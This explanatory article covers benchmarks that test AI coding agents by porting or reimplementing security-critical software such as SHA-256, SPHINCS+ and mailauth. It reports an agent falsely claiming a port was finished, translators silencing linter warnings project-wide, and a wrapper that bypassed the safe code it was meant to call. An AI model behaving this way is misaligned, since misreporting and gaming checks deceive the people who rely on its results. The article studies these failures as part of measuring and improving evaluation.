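# Porting and Reimplementing Security-Critical Software as a Test of AI Coding Ability

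## Why existing security software makes a coding test

A porting or reimplementation benchmark tests AI coding ability by having a model rebuild an existing program, called the target program. The model works as a coding agent, running commands, editing files and running tests in a loop until it finishes or exhausts its budget. The target program defines what the new one should do, so evaluators can score the new program by running both on the same inputs and comparing the outputs, without reading the new code.

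In a port, the agent has the original source code and rewrites it in another language, often from C into Rust. In a black-box reimplementation, the agent has only documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and it must work out the program's behaviour from those. A port can keep the original's division into files and functions, but a black-box reimplementation "requires devising a structure for the entire program", according to a passage quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026).

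Software is security-critical when its faults can expose secrets, admit forged data or give an attacker control. Parsers, which turn incoming bytes into data a program can use, are a common example because the bytes may come from anyone. Dan Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, a US military research programme on translating C code, attributes "arguably" 80% of catalogued vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs to hand-written parsers (*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, 2026). His example is Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL. The code trusted a length field in an incoming message, so an attacker could send a false length and read memory that held secrets.

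A cryptographic library is a collection of routines that other programs call to protect data. Its hash functions reduce a message of any length to a short fingerprint called a digest. Ciphers scramble data so that only someone with the key can read it. Signature schemes let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a private key and has not changed since. Protocols such as TLS, which secures web traffic, combine these parts into an exchange of messages between two machines. The parts depend on one another. For example, a signature scheme usually signs a message's digest, so a faulty hash function breaks the signatures built on it.

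### One task from start to finish

SHA-256 is a hash function small enough to follow by hand for a few steps. Suppose an agent has to write it in Rust from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), and the test message is "abc".

1. The program pads the message. Three letters at eight bits each make 24 bits. The program appends a single 1, then 423 zeros, then the number 24 written in 64 bits, which brings the total to exactly 512 bits, or one block.
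2. It cuts the block into sixteen 32-bit words, W₀ to W₁₅, and extends them to sixty-four with the rule Wₜ = σ₁(Wₜ₋₂) + Wₜ₋₇ + σ₀(Wₜ₋₁₅) + Wₜ₋₁₆. The functions σ₀ and σ₁ mix rotated and shifted copies of a word. For "abc", W₀ is 61626380 in hexadecimal, W₁₅ is 00000018 and everything between is zero, so W₁₆ comes out as 61626380 again.
3. Eight working variables, a to h, start from fixed constants (the leading fractional bits of the square roots of the first eight primes). In each of 64 rounds the program computes two temporary values from these variables, one word Wₜ and one further constant. It then moves each variable down one place, adding the first temporary value into e and putting the sum of both into a.
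4. It adds the eight results to the eight starting constants and joins them into a 256-bit digest.

All the additions are modulo 2³², so the program throws away any carry beyond 32 bits. A port can go wrong on this sort of detail. C discards the carry automatically for unsigned 32-bit numbers, but Python's integers grow to hold it. In Rust, ordinary addition halts a debug build on overflow, so the agent has to request wrapping addition explicitly.

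The correct output is already public. *SHAs, HMAC-SHAs, and HKDF* (Eastlake and Hansen, 2011), an internet engineering document, lists the SHA-256 digest of "abc" as ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad. A test vector is a published input paired with the exact output that a correct cryptographic implementation must give. The grader runs the agent's program on "abc" and compares the 64 hexadecimal digits it returns with the published ones. A program with even one wrong rotation has a negligible chance of passing, because the error scrambles the whole digest.

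One vector is still a weak test. The message "abc" fits in a single block, so a program that mishandles the second block of a longer message would pass. Eastlake and Hansen's next vector is 56 letters (448 bits) long, so its padding extends into a second block. Their ten SHA-256 vectors also include a million repetitions of the letter "a" and messages that end partway through a byte. A program could also pass the "abc" test by printing a stored copy of the expected digest.

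Benchmarks therefore use held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works. To write these tests, the evaluators need a source of correct answers to new inputs, called a test oracle. Any trusted SHA-256 program can serve as the oracle here, because it can compute the correct hashes for as many new messages as the evaluators need. Eastlake and Hansen's document also includes a C implementation. The exercise is a port if the agent may read that code, and a black-box reimplementation if it gets only the compiled program and its documentation. The evaluators can grade both with the same tests.

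This method is easy to apply to hash functions, since the same message always gives the same digest. But many signature schemes draw a fresh random number for each signature, so the grader has to either fix that number or check that the original program accepts the new program's signatures.

Benchmarks usually summarize results as a solve rate, the share of attempts that meet the benchmark's threshold for success, which is often passing every test. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), two Intel researchers, had GPT-5.4 translate 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines into Rust without feedback from tests. The translations passed 87.8% of individual tests, but only 63 of the 80 projects, or 79%, passed all of theirs. The stricter count makes more sense for security-critical code, because a cipher that fails on even a few inputs is broken.

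Even a perfect score does not prove that a program is secure, as NIST states in the hash standard: "conformance to this Standard does not assure that a particular implementation is secure". A program can return every digest correctly and still leak a secret, for instance through its running time if the code is not constant-time.

### Large tasks without a human judge

Existing software appeals to people who measure AI because it makes large test tasks practical. Someone can write the page of instructions and handful of tests for a short coding exercise in an afternoon. A task that would occupy an engineer for weeks needs a long specification and thousands of correct answers, and an expert would need days to judge the result by eye. An existing program supplies both the specification and the answers. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of black-box reimplementation, can therefore test how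 large a software project AI can complete on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs in MirrorCode would take an engineer weeks to months without AI help.

Some benchmarks instead test what a model knows about cryptography or whether it can break it. One of these, *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 capture-the-flag challenges and 30 proof problems. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model receives flawed encryption code and its output, and has to recover a hidden message. One challenge encrypts the same message m twice with RSA, a public-key cipher, using the same modulus n but different exponents, 71 and 101. Because 71 × 37 − 101 × 26 = 1, multiplying the 37th power of the first ciphertext by the inverse of the 26th power of the second, modulo n, gives m without the private key.

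Seeing that trick takes insight into one weakness, while writing a usable RSA library takes thousands of lines that all have to be right, and neither skill guarantees the other. Even within Wang and colleagues' own test, the best of 17 models, now superseded, beat human experts on the multiple-choice questions and came close on proofs, but did much worse on the challenges.

Grading differs too. A captured flag is easy to check, and comparing two digests requires no calibration against human graders. To grade the proofs, however, Wang and colleagues needed scoring criteria written by experts and two further language models, each of which marked every answer three times. The models' marks correlated well with those of human experts (about 0.90).

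### Getting old C code into safer languages

Governments and companies have a more practical interest in ports. Much security-critical software is written in C, which does not stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory allotted to it, a protection called memory safety. Wallach gives the example of a toy password check that copies whatever the user types into an eight-byte space. A nearby variable records whether the password was correct. A long enough input overwrites that variable, and the program lets the user in without the correct password.

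The Rust compiler prevents this class of fault by rejecting code that it cannot prove is memory-safe, although programmers can switch off some of the checks in blocks marked "unsafe". Most other memory-safe languages rely on a garbage collector, a background process that reclaims memory and can interrupt the program. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) explain in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* that Rust has no garbage collector, runs about as fast as C and can call C code directly, so engineers can replace an old system piece by piece.

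*The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, makes the broadest argument for using AI to translate existing code. It starts from the estimate that around 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code stem from memory errors. Translating the code into Rust eliminates this whole class of errors, which patches fix only one at a time. The obstacle has been labour, since converting a moderately sized C codebase takes several person-years of scarce Rust expertise. IFP holds that AI has now reduced this labour so much that human review is the bottleneck. It does not expect the market to act, because the libraries that thousands of companies depend on often have a few volunteer maintainers and no budget.

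IFP therefore wants a time-limited non-profit, with about $100 million over five years from public and private sources, to secure 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030. It would start with parsing libraries, network protocols and system utilities. The best candidates are widely used, have too few maintainers and already have enough tests to check a translation. Benchmark designers look for roughly the same things in a target program.

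The 70% figure, as Wallach presents it, describes products such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows and may not hold for small libraries. IFP's estimate of about $2 billion in savings assumes $4.8 million per exploited incident, a 0.5% chance that any given vulnerability is exploited, and $3,000 per fix. On those assumptions, each avoided vulnerability saves $27,000, so the 100 million lines would have to contain about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities for the savings to reach $2 billion. If there are fewer, the savings shrink in proportion.

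IFP's budget works out at $1 a line. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 a line, so IFP is counting on a thousandfold drop. Arvinte and Cornelius offer some support. They translated about 112,000 lines of C, a command-line tool built on the version-control library libgit2, for roughly $2,500 in model fees, or two cents a line. The result compiled, but some of its commands crashed at once. After eight person-hours of repair, the official benchmark script ran, and the researchers confirmed exact output for one command. Generating the Rust is evidently cheap, but the cost of showing that all of it behaves correctly is much less certain, and IFP assumes that about 70% of its budget would go on expert staff.

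IFP concedes that existing tests may not be enough to establish equivalence, that users may be slow to adopt the new libraries, and that attackers will turn to other weaknesses. Log4j, which IFP cites as an under-maintained library, illustrates the last point because its severe 2021 flaw was in code written in Java, a memory-safe language.

TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), is the research counterpart to that proposal and predates it. Wallach dates the idea to December 2022. DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024) made the programme public in July 2024 and notes that the Defense Department's long-lived systems depend disproportionately on languages like C. Work began in June 2025 with six teams, whose methods range from machine learning to programming-language theory. One group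 received $5 million to combine language models with formal methods so that its tools can verify their own translations, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams and publishes the programme's benchmark.

DARPA's stated goal is Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would write. An existing tool, c2rust, converts C mechanically but doesn't meet that goal, because its output is largely unsafe Rust that keeps the original's dangers. Full automation is still an aspiration, and Okhravi and colleagues expect human judgement to stay essential.

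Wallach considers translating the code easier than showing that the translation is equivalent. A team will replace working C code only if it has good evidence that the Rust version is equivalent, and old codebases often lack thorough tests. It is also not always clear what equivalence should mean. Wallach gives the example of a one-line C program that greets the user by a name typed on the command line. If no name is given, the C version can crash, and so can c2rust's translation, while a hand-written Rust version prints the greeting with the name left blank. A grader that uses the original program as the answer key would mark the hand-written version wrong on that input, even though it is the better program.

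## Porting a cryptographic library when the source is given

Okhravi and colleagues, who built the TRACTOR benchmark at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, settle arguments like the one over the greeting program with the rule "C means what LLVM does". LLVM is the compiler toolkit that turns the C source into a running program. If that program reliably gives a certain output, the Rust version has to give it too, even where the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined. For now, however, the automatic score excludes inputs that trigger known undefined behaviour, such as an overlong password that overwrites the data next to it in memory, and the evaluators assess these informally. The pass rate therefore covers mostly inputs on which the original worked properly, and safety has to be measured separately.

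### What a translator receives

By September 2026 the laboratory had released two batteries of small C programs and three larger "milestone projects". Battery 01 keeps to C that maps easily onto Rust. Its programs don't allocate memory at run time or run anything in parallel, and they use pointers only in simple ways. Battery 02 adds run-time memory allocation, multiple pointers to the same data, function pointers, and a few entries from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Some programs are pieces of real projects. The evaluators wrote others, sometimes with a language model's help, each to exercise one feature of C. The milestone projects are a library for Perlin noise (a smooth random pattern common in computer graphics), the SPHINCS+ signature library, and a modified version of libgit2.

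A translator receives the C source and the files needed to build it, but no test vectors. It runs in a container in Amazon's cloud, may call an outside language model, and writes its Rust code to separate storage. The teams in the DARPA programme had some of the test cases for six months before the evaluation, and the evaluators held back the rest.

For a program that runs on its own, a test vector lists the command-line arguments, input and environment settings, along with the text and return code that the C program produces. The translator may reorganise such a program freely, but has less freedom with a library, whose public functions must keep their names and arguments so that existing C programs can call them without modification. To test a library port, the evaluators load the compiled library, call a function with a given state and compare the resulting state with the expected one.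 They also run every vector on the original C to check that the expected answer is right.

### SPHINCS+ and its many builds

SPHINCS+ is a signature scheme that NIST has standardised because it should withstand quantum computers. Its security depends only on hash functions. Its smallest part is a one-time signature called WOTS+. In a typical version, the signer hashes a secret random value 15 times in a row, and the last value is the public key. To sign the number 6, the signer reveals the value after six hashes, and anyone can check it by hashing it nine more times and comparing the result with the public key. A forger can't run the hash backwards to sign a smaller number, and a checksum prevents them from hashing forwards to sign a larger one. A real signature uses many such chains, and each set of chains is safe to use only once. SPHINCS+ therefore has an enormous number of sets, which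 it joins using Merkle trees. In a Merkle tree, neighbouring keys are hashed in pairs, then the results are hashed in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. The root of the top tree is part of the overall public key. A related scheme called FORS signs the message's digest, and the one-time keys sign the FORS public key and the roots of the lower trees.

TRACTOR's version combines Eyal Ronen's implementation, which builds on NIST's reference code, with the BLAKE hash function from a public collection of cryptographic software. Okhravi and colleagues cut the library back to roughly the C features of Battery 01. NIST's published test vectors don't fit a BLAKE build because the standard uses other hash functions, so the expected outputs have to come from the altered C code. The changes also make it harder for a model to pass by recalling an existing public port.

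The evaluators then rearranged the project so that one source tree builds several libraries in several configurations. In C, a build setting can include or exclude whole blocks of code before compilation. It can also change a constant such as the length of a hash value, and with it the size of every array that holds one. The same source can therefore produce many different programs, and three independent on-off settings give eight combinations. A translator that builds the C once and translates the result may get one configuration right and lose the others. To keep them all, it has to find every setting, work out which combinations make sense, and express them through Rust's build system. Tests of one configuration may not reveal errors in another.

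### Why one wrong bit ruins the output

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) describes a typical translation error in a function that packs four bytes into one 32-bit number. The C code widens each byte before shifting it into place. The Rust version, produced by a translator called FLOURINE, shifted each byte while it was still only eight bits wide. The shift had no effect, so the function added the four bytes together. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returned 337, where the C returned 775,475,992. The two versions agree when the last three bytes are zero, so a careless test could pass.

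Hash functions begin by packing message bytes into words in much the same way, and there the mistake would be hard to miss. A good hash function changes about half of its output bits when one input bit changes. In SPHINCS+, the output of one hash is often the input of the next, so a wrong bit near the start of a chain gives a wrong chain end, then a wrong leaf in the tree, and then wrong values up to the root. With 16-byte hash values, the chance that a damaged value matches the right one is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. A wrong shift, a lost carry or a reversed byte order will therefore usually make the first test vector that reaches it fail. By contrast, a rounding error in the last digit barely changes a Perlin noise pattern, and TRACTOR's test format lets evaluators accept approximate matches for such numbers.

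Errors are easy to see only if the grader compares the port with the original. A port that signs and verifies with the same faulty hash will accept its own signatures, so checking that it can verify a message it signed shows little. The grader has to run both versions with the same random seed and compare their signatures byte for byte. Errors in verification are also harder to detect, because it returns only yes or no. A port that accepts every signature would pass every test that uses a genuine one, so the test vectors need to include forged signatures too. A bug that only a rare input triggers can also go undetected through any number of ordinary tests.

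When a port is tested against the original's output, it must reproduce any bug that affects that output. Momeu (2026), in *I Spent $174 Transpiling 12 Open-Source C Projects (28K Lines) to Rust*, had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 port a SPHINCS+ library of about 5,000 lines. The library was probably TRACTOR's version, since it also uses BLAKE and the work shares a DARPA funding agreement with Arvinte and Cornelius's. BLAKE's update function expects a length in bits, but Momeu's team deliberately made the C test program pass a length in bytes, so each call hashed only 2 of the intended 16 bytes. The agent pointed out the mismatch and then reproduced it, and the port's final digest matched the original's.

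### Measuring safety and code quality

A Rust port gains little safety if it relies on "unsafe" blocks, where the code may follow a raw pointer (a bare memory address) or change a global variable. The simplest measure of this reliance is the share of lines inside such blocks. Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *ORBIT* to compare the mechanical converter c2rust with ORBIT, their system for guiding coding agents through a translation. The c2rust output averaged 69.6% unsafe lines across the 15 programs that compiled, while ORBIT's output averaged about 0.1% across 24 programs.

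Line counts depend on how much code the programmer puts inside each unsafe block, and a hundred-line block may hold a single risky operation. Okhravi and colleagues therefore modified the Rust compiler to count the risky operations instead. Even this count doesn't show whether an operation was necessary. A library port needs some unsafe code to interface with its C callers, ideally a thin wrapper that passes the data to safe code. One TRACTOR team's translator produced a safe function with an unsafe wrapper around it, but the wrapper contained its own copy of the logic and never called the safe function. To keep unsafe code out of the core translation, Arvinte and Cornelius put a line at the top of each of its modules that makes the compiler reject unsafe code, and they generate the wrappers separately.

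Safe Rust can still fail. For example, a program that tries to read past the end of an array stops instead of leaking memory, and attackers can use such crashes to take a service down. Wallach links a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to a related fault, in which Rust code assumed that a value was present when it wasn't. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) reports that newer translation methods reduce some unsafe patterns but often add new risks of crashing, slower code and problems between parallel threads. No automatic method consistently matched human translations.

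The TRACTOR evaluators judge code quality with both automatic checks and human review. Clippy, a standard Rust linter, flags likely mistakes and clumsy style, but a translator can silence its warnings with a single line, and Okhravi and colleagues have seen translations that did so for a whole project. Reviewers therefore also read the code and score it from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including how it handles errors and divides ownership of data. A score of 1 means a reviewer would reject the code outright, and a 5 means it could serve as a teaching example. The evaluators also measure how long translation takes and how much time and memory the finished program uses.

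### Results on TRACTOR's tasks

Okhravi and colleagues publish the benchmark without scores. The figures in the table come from the official evaluation of Battery 01, as Farrukh and colleagues cite it, and from three groups that ran their own translators.

| Translator | Tasks | Passed | Could the translator use the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six TRACTOR teams | Battery 01, 150 programs | 82.2% on average, from 48.0% to 98.7% | No |
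| ORBIT (Farrukh and colleagues) | 13 of the hardest programs in Battery 01 | 9 | No |
| IDEAS with GPT-5.4 (Arvinte and Cornelius) | Battery 02, 80 projects | 63, or 70 with test feedback | Only for the second figure |
| IDEAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Arvinte and Cornelius) | Battery 02, 80 projects | 73, or 75 with test feedback | Only for the second figure |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 (Momeu) | 46 tasks, including SPHINCS+ and Perlin noise | 46 | Yes |

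Farrukh and colleagues compare ORBIT's 9 out of 13 (69%) with the teams' scores on the whole battery, but those 13 programs were much harder than average. On the same 13, the six teams succeeded in 38 of 78 attempts, or 49%. This comparison makes ORBIT look better, but it would favour any newcomer, because Farrukh and colleagues picked the programs on which these teams had failed most. ORBIT failed one program because it used Rust's single-precision power function where the C code used double precision, so the results differed slightly. It passed 62.5% of that program's vectors.

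In IDEAS, ordinary software picks each piece of C and decides where the translation goes, and the model only translates, so the figures don't strictly measure a coding agent. Without feedback, Sonnet 4.6 passed 99% of individual tests but failed at least one test in 7 of the 80 projects. Feedback from tests helped GPT-5.4 more than it helped Sonnet. Where a project has no tests, a model can apparently write them. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview generate tests for 68 of the libraries. These tests covered 88% of the code's branches on average and worked as well for feedback as the expert-written ones.

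SPHINCS+ was the hardest of Momeu's 46 tasks. The agent needed 265 turns and $18.81 in model fees, while the simpler projects averaged 62 turns. The port is about 19% slower than the C version at signing and about 7% slower at generating keys and verifying. The agent read the test vectors at the start, which makes the port's perfect score less impressive. But the agent also had to call the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and match their outputs byte for byte. Because hash errors spread so badly, this is decent evidence that the port computes the right signatures, at least in the configuration Momeu tested.

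Hidden vectors also miss defects. Hassnain re-tested 149 translations that a tool called ACTOR had produced from TRACTOR programs, running each one beside its C original on newly generated inputs, and found 36 defective. ACTOR had counted 26 of the 36 as correct because they passed the hidden vectors. Of those 26, 14 differed from the C only in how they read numbers. For example, C's input functions skip a space before "12", but Rust's standard parser rejects it. Another nine crashed on missing items or on text in an unexpected encoding. The true number of defects is probably higher, since Hassnain's method caught only about 42% of the bugs planted to test it. A signature library works mostly on fixed-length blocks of bytes, so it has fewer opportunities for this sort of error than a program that reads text.

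### Larger programs and other languages

SPHINCS+ has about 5,000 lines, which is small for real software. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on porting 21 open-source programs, from 14 to 211,000 lines long, between pairs of languages drawn from a set of eight. Li and colleagues chose programs that communicate only through a command line or web requests, so that the same tests work in any language. This rules out libraries such as SPHINCS+. Most of the 11,616 tests come from the projects' own test suites, and Li and colleagues checked that each original program passed all of its tests before using those tests on the ports. The agents received the full source, the build commands and four hours, and never saw the tests.

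Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 passed 48.2% of tests, averaged over the 21 programs. OpenCode, an open-source agent, passed 43.0% with GPT-5.2 and 42.0% with Opus 4.5, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.2 passed 30.4%. Program size mattered far more than the choice of agent. On the three programs under 10,000 lines, the average was 91.3%, and ten of the twelve runs passed every test. The average fell to 66.9% on the six programs between 10,000 and 50,000 lines, and to 15.3% on the twelve larger ones.

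Part of that collapse comes from agents stopping early. Their average running times ranged from 16 to 39 minutes, out of the four hours allowed. Codex CLI stopped after writing 1,059 lines of its port of Hugo, a website generator with 122,000 lines of Go. Small mistakes can also make most tests fail. One port of a line-counting tool failed 96% of its tests because its counts were off by one.

The program closest to security work was gitleaks, which searches code for leaked passwords and keys. Both agents that used Opus 4.5 passed more than 90% of its 35 tests, while both that used GPT-5.2 passed less than 6%. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences between the pattern-matching engines of Go and Rust. Some patterns that work in one fail silently in the other, so a port could run without errors and still miss leaked secrets.

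These models date from November and December 2025, and both companies have since released stronger ones. Earlier results of this kind quickly became outdated. On *CRUST-Bench*, a set of 100 C projects to port to safe Rust, OpenAI's o1, the best of the first models tested, solved 15% of the tasks, or 37% with feedback from the compiler and tests. ORBIT later solved 22 of 24 projects from the same set, most of them over 1,000 lines, with an openly available model. The same model solved only 6 with CRUST-Bench's own repair loop. Much of the gain therefore came from the software around the model. For very large programs, the libgit2 translation is more recent evidence than RepoMod-Bench. It compiled but needed human repair.

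### From visible tests to unseen ones

Momeu's agent could see its tests, as can most agents in practical use. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a perfect score on visible tests indicates a correct port. Its system, Reboot, ported six interpreters, programs that run code written in another language. None is cryptographic, but interpreters are security-critical because they often run scripts from strangers.

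Reboot first strips features such as regular expressions from the C program, one step at a time, until only a tiny working version remains. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, this version can do little more than print a fixed message. Reboot translates the tiny version into Rust and then restores the features in order, running the tests at each step. Separate agents check the translating agent's work, since it sometimes reports that it has finished when it hasn't. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, each port took 28 to 90 hours and cost between about $460 and $1,780. A person had to intervene 1 to 11 times per port, for about five minutes each time.

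All six ports passed every visible test. One researcher then spent 10 to 20 hours per program preparing new tests with a coding agent's help, and took the expected answers from the original C program.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Visible tests passed | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (92%) |
| awk | 6,332 | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (79%) |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (79%) |
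| mujs | 17,090 | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (75%) |
| picoc | 8,486 | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (70%) |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (62%) |

Across all six, the ports passed 820 of 1,096 unseen tests, or 75%. The mujs port was also tested on an official JavaScript test suite, which the researchers did not write, and passed 84% of the 9,853 tests that the C version passes.

The visible tests had reasonable coverage, running between 74% and 88% of the lines of C code. Coverage was 88% for both Wren and mujs, yet the Wren port scored 92% on unseen tests and the mujs port scored 75%, since running a line once doesn't check everything it can do. Ports with more visible tests mostly did better, but pocketpy had both the fewest test files and the most code. With six programs and one run each, it is hard to separate the effect of the number of tests from that of code size.

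A hash-based signature library should show a smaller gap. An interpreter has hundreds of mostly independent features, so a test of loops won't catch a fault in regular expressions. But signing a single message with SPHINCS+ runs most of the signing code, and a mistake almost anywhere in that code changes the signature. This prediction is based on the structure of the code, and Momeu reports no scores on unseen tests that could confirm it.

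Wang and colleagues also reintroduced 20 of mujs's past vulnerabilities into its C code and translated the result to Rust. The Rust version had none of the memory faults among them, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after releasing it. A port can evidently remove such faults and still run some scripts incorrectly.

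## Rebuilding a program without seeing its source

An agent porting a C library can read the source to settle any doubt about what the original does. Without the source, it has to run the program on different inputs and study the outputs, which works much better for some programs than others. If the program reorders the columns of a table, ten well-chosen inputs are enough to learn most of what it does. But an agent can't work out the rounds and constants of SHA-256 even from ten million inputs, because a good hash function's output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the method. It can rebuild a SHA-256 program only if it recognises the algorithm, from the documentation or a familiar digest, and already knows how to write it. It then needs the original mainly to check its own version.

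### How a MirrorCode task works

Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and launched it in June 2026. For each task, the agent receives a compiled program that it can run with any arguments but can't read, along with the program's documentation, some example tests and an instruction to write the new version in a particular language. It has no internet connection, which Epoch AI says keeps it from looking up the original source or using third-party libraries. The ban on libraries probably matters more for cryptographic programs than for most others. An engineer would normally take a cipher such as RSA from a well-tested library, but the agent has to write whatever the language's standard library lacks.

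The agent then works in a loop in which it can run shell commands, edit files and call a tool that scores its current code on the visible tests without ending the session. When the record of its work grows too long for the model to process at once, the surrounding software condenses it, so a single attempt can last for days. An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

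Once the agent submits its code, the evaluators copy it into a separate environment without the original program and run all the tests. Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests, drawn from the original project's test suite, real-world data and inputs that language models helped to write. To pass a test, the new program has to print exactly the same text as the original, including any error messages. The evaluators hold out 34% of the tests on average and count a task as solved only if all the tests pass.

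### One failed test out of 2,001

In the launch evaluation, solve rates were 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Failed attempts usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. The developers estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

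The models did better collectively than any one of them did alone. Clark quotes the paper's finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. Another four had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests, and the other four never reached 99%. Counting only the best run for each program is generous, because the models attempted most programs in six languages. An agent that succeeds one time in five has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in six independent tries.

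Eight programs never had a perfect run, including gotree, the benchmark's best-known success. Gotree is a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI help would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251. But the best versions passed only 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so gotree is unsolved under the benchmark's rule. They all failed on an unusual case in a little-used command that edits date annotations.

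Requiring every test to pass is a demanding rule. If each of the 2,001 tests had an independent 99.95% chance of passing, a run would pass all of them only 37% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, since one misunderstanding can break a whole group of related tests, so perfect runs are more common than this calculation suggests. Even so, an all-tests threshold mostly measures whether the agent found the last few odd cases and is a poor measure of how much of the program works.

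Loose wording about success also makes two reports appear to conflict. Clark reports that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt Apple's configuration language pkl, which has 61,000 lines of code. The Decoder reports that no model solved any program in the benchmark's "large" group. Both would be right if pkl, like gotree, fell just short of a perfect score, or if it belongs to a smaller size group.

Line counts can also exaggerate the difficulty. Clark lists a target called qsv_select at 87,000 lines, though it only selects and reorders the columns of a data file. The figure presumably covers the larger toolkit the command belongs to. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's launch notice argues that most of the targets are collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so an agent can build them one small piece at a time. Gotree fits that description to some extent, since it averages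 about 400 lines per command. The objection is weaker for an interpreter such as pkl's, whose features all have to work together.

Epoch AI also runs a regularly updated leaderboard with different rules. It uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two languages, with three attempts at each task. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens (fragments of words) but must finish within seven days. In the paper's evaluation, attempts at small and medium programs had a billion tokens, and no attempt had a time limit. Leaving out the small programs lowers the scores and the larger token budget probably raises them, while the time limit would have cut off the 19-day attempt. The 56% is therefore a launch score for mid-2026 models and is not directly comparable with leaderboard scores.

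### Mailauth and the other security-critical targets

Epoch AI lists cryptography among MirrorCode's fields, along with Unix utilities, data formats, bioinformatics, interpreters, static analysis and compression. If security-critical software includes anything that parses untrusted input, the interpreters, the decompressors and many of the data tools qualify too. Results vary widely among the programs that Clark and The Decoder name. Every model reliably rebuilt uuid, a small program that generates identifiers, some kinds of which are hashes of a name. Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, perhaps with a flaw or two. The agents did worst on mailauth, ruff and giac_subset. Mailauth, an email authentication library, is the clearest example of security software among the named programs. Ruff checks and formats Python code, and giac_subset is a mathematics package.

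Mailauth exists because email's delivery protocol, SMTP, was designed without a way to confirm who sent a message. Anyone could put any address in the "From" line. Mail servers now use several additions to the protocol to catch forgeries, and mailauth implements the main ones:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving program compares the address of the connecting server with that list.
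- With DKIM, the sending server signs the message, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names.
- DMARC connects these checks to the address that the reader sees. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeded for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy that tells receivers what to do with messages that fail.

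The DKIM check shows how much detail is involved. Mail servers often alter a message's spacing in transit, so the program first puts the message into a standard form. Under the "relaxed" rules, it shrinks each run of spaces in the body to a single space, removes spaces from the ends of lines and drops blank lines at the end. It hashes the result and compares the digest with the one in the signature header. Then it standardises the headers that the signer listed, adds the signature header with the signature's value left blank, and uses the public key to check the signature over this text. An empty body counts as one line break under the "simple" rules but as nothing under the relaxed rules, so a program that confuses the two gets a different digest and rejects a genuine message.

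Clark quotes the result for mailauth without explaining it, but the design of the task suggests a few reasons. The agent can't install a cryptographic library, so in some languages it may have to write RSA itself. It also can't look up the email standards, so it has to rely on the documentation, its training and experiments with the original. Experiments help less with cryptographic checks than with most other features, because if the original rejects a signature that the agent's version accepts, the mismatch doesn't show which of a dozen steps went wrong. Finally, mailauth has to report the outcome of several checks on every message, and the test requires an exact match, so a single wrong detail in the report fails it.

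An all-tests threshold suits a program like mailauth better than it suits gotree, because attackers look for inputs on which two programs disagree. For example, one program may check the first of two "From" lines while another displays the second. A reimplementation that reads headers slightly differently from the original could create such a disagreement. But a version fails the threshold whether it has this kind of flaw or only a misplaced comma in its report, so the solve rate alone doesn't show whether the agents' versions of mailauth would let forged mail through.

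### ProgramBench

A month before MirrorCode's launch, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set agents essentially the same task, with much worse results. The team, mostly at Meta, had nine models rebuild each of 200 open-source programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, again without internet access. No model fully solved any task. The best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

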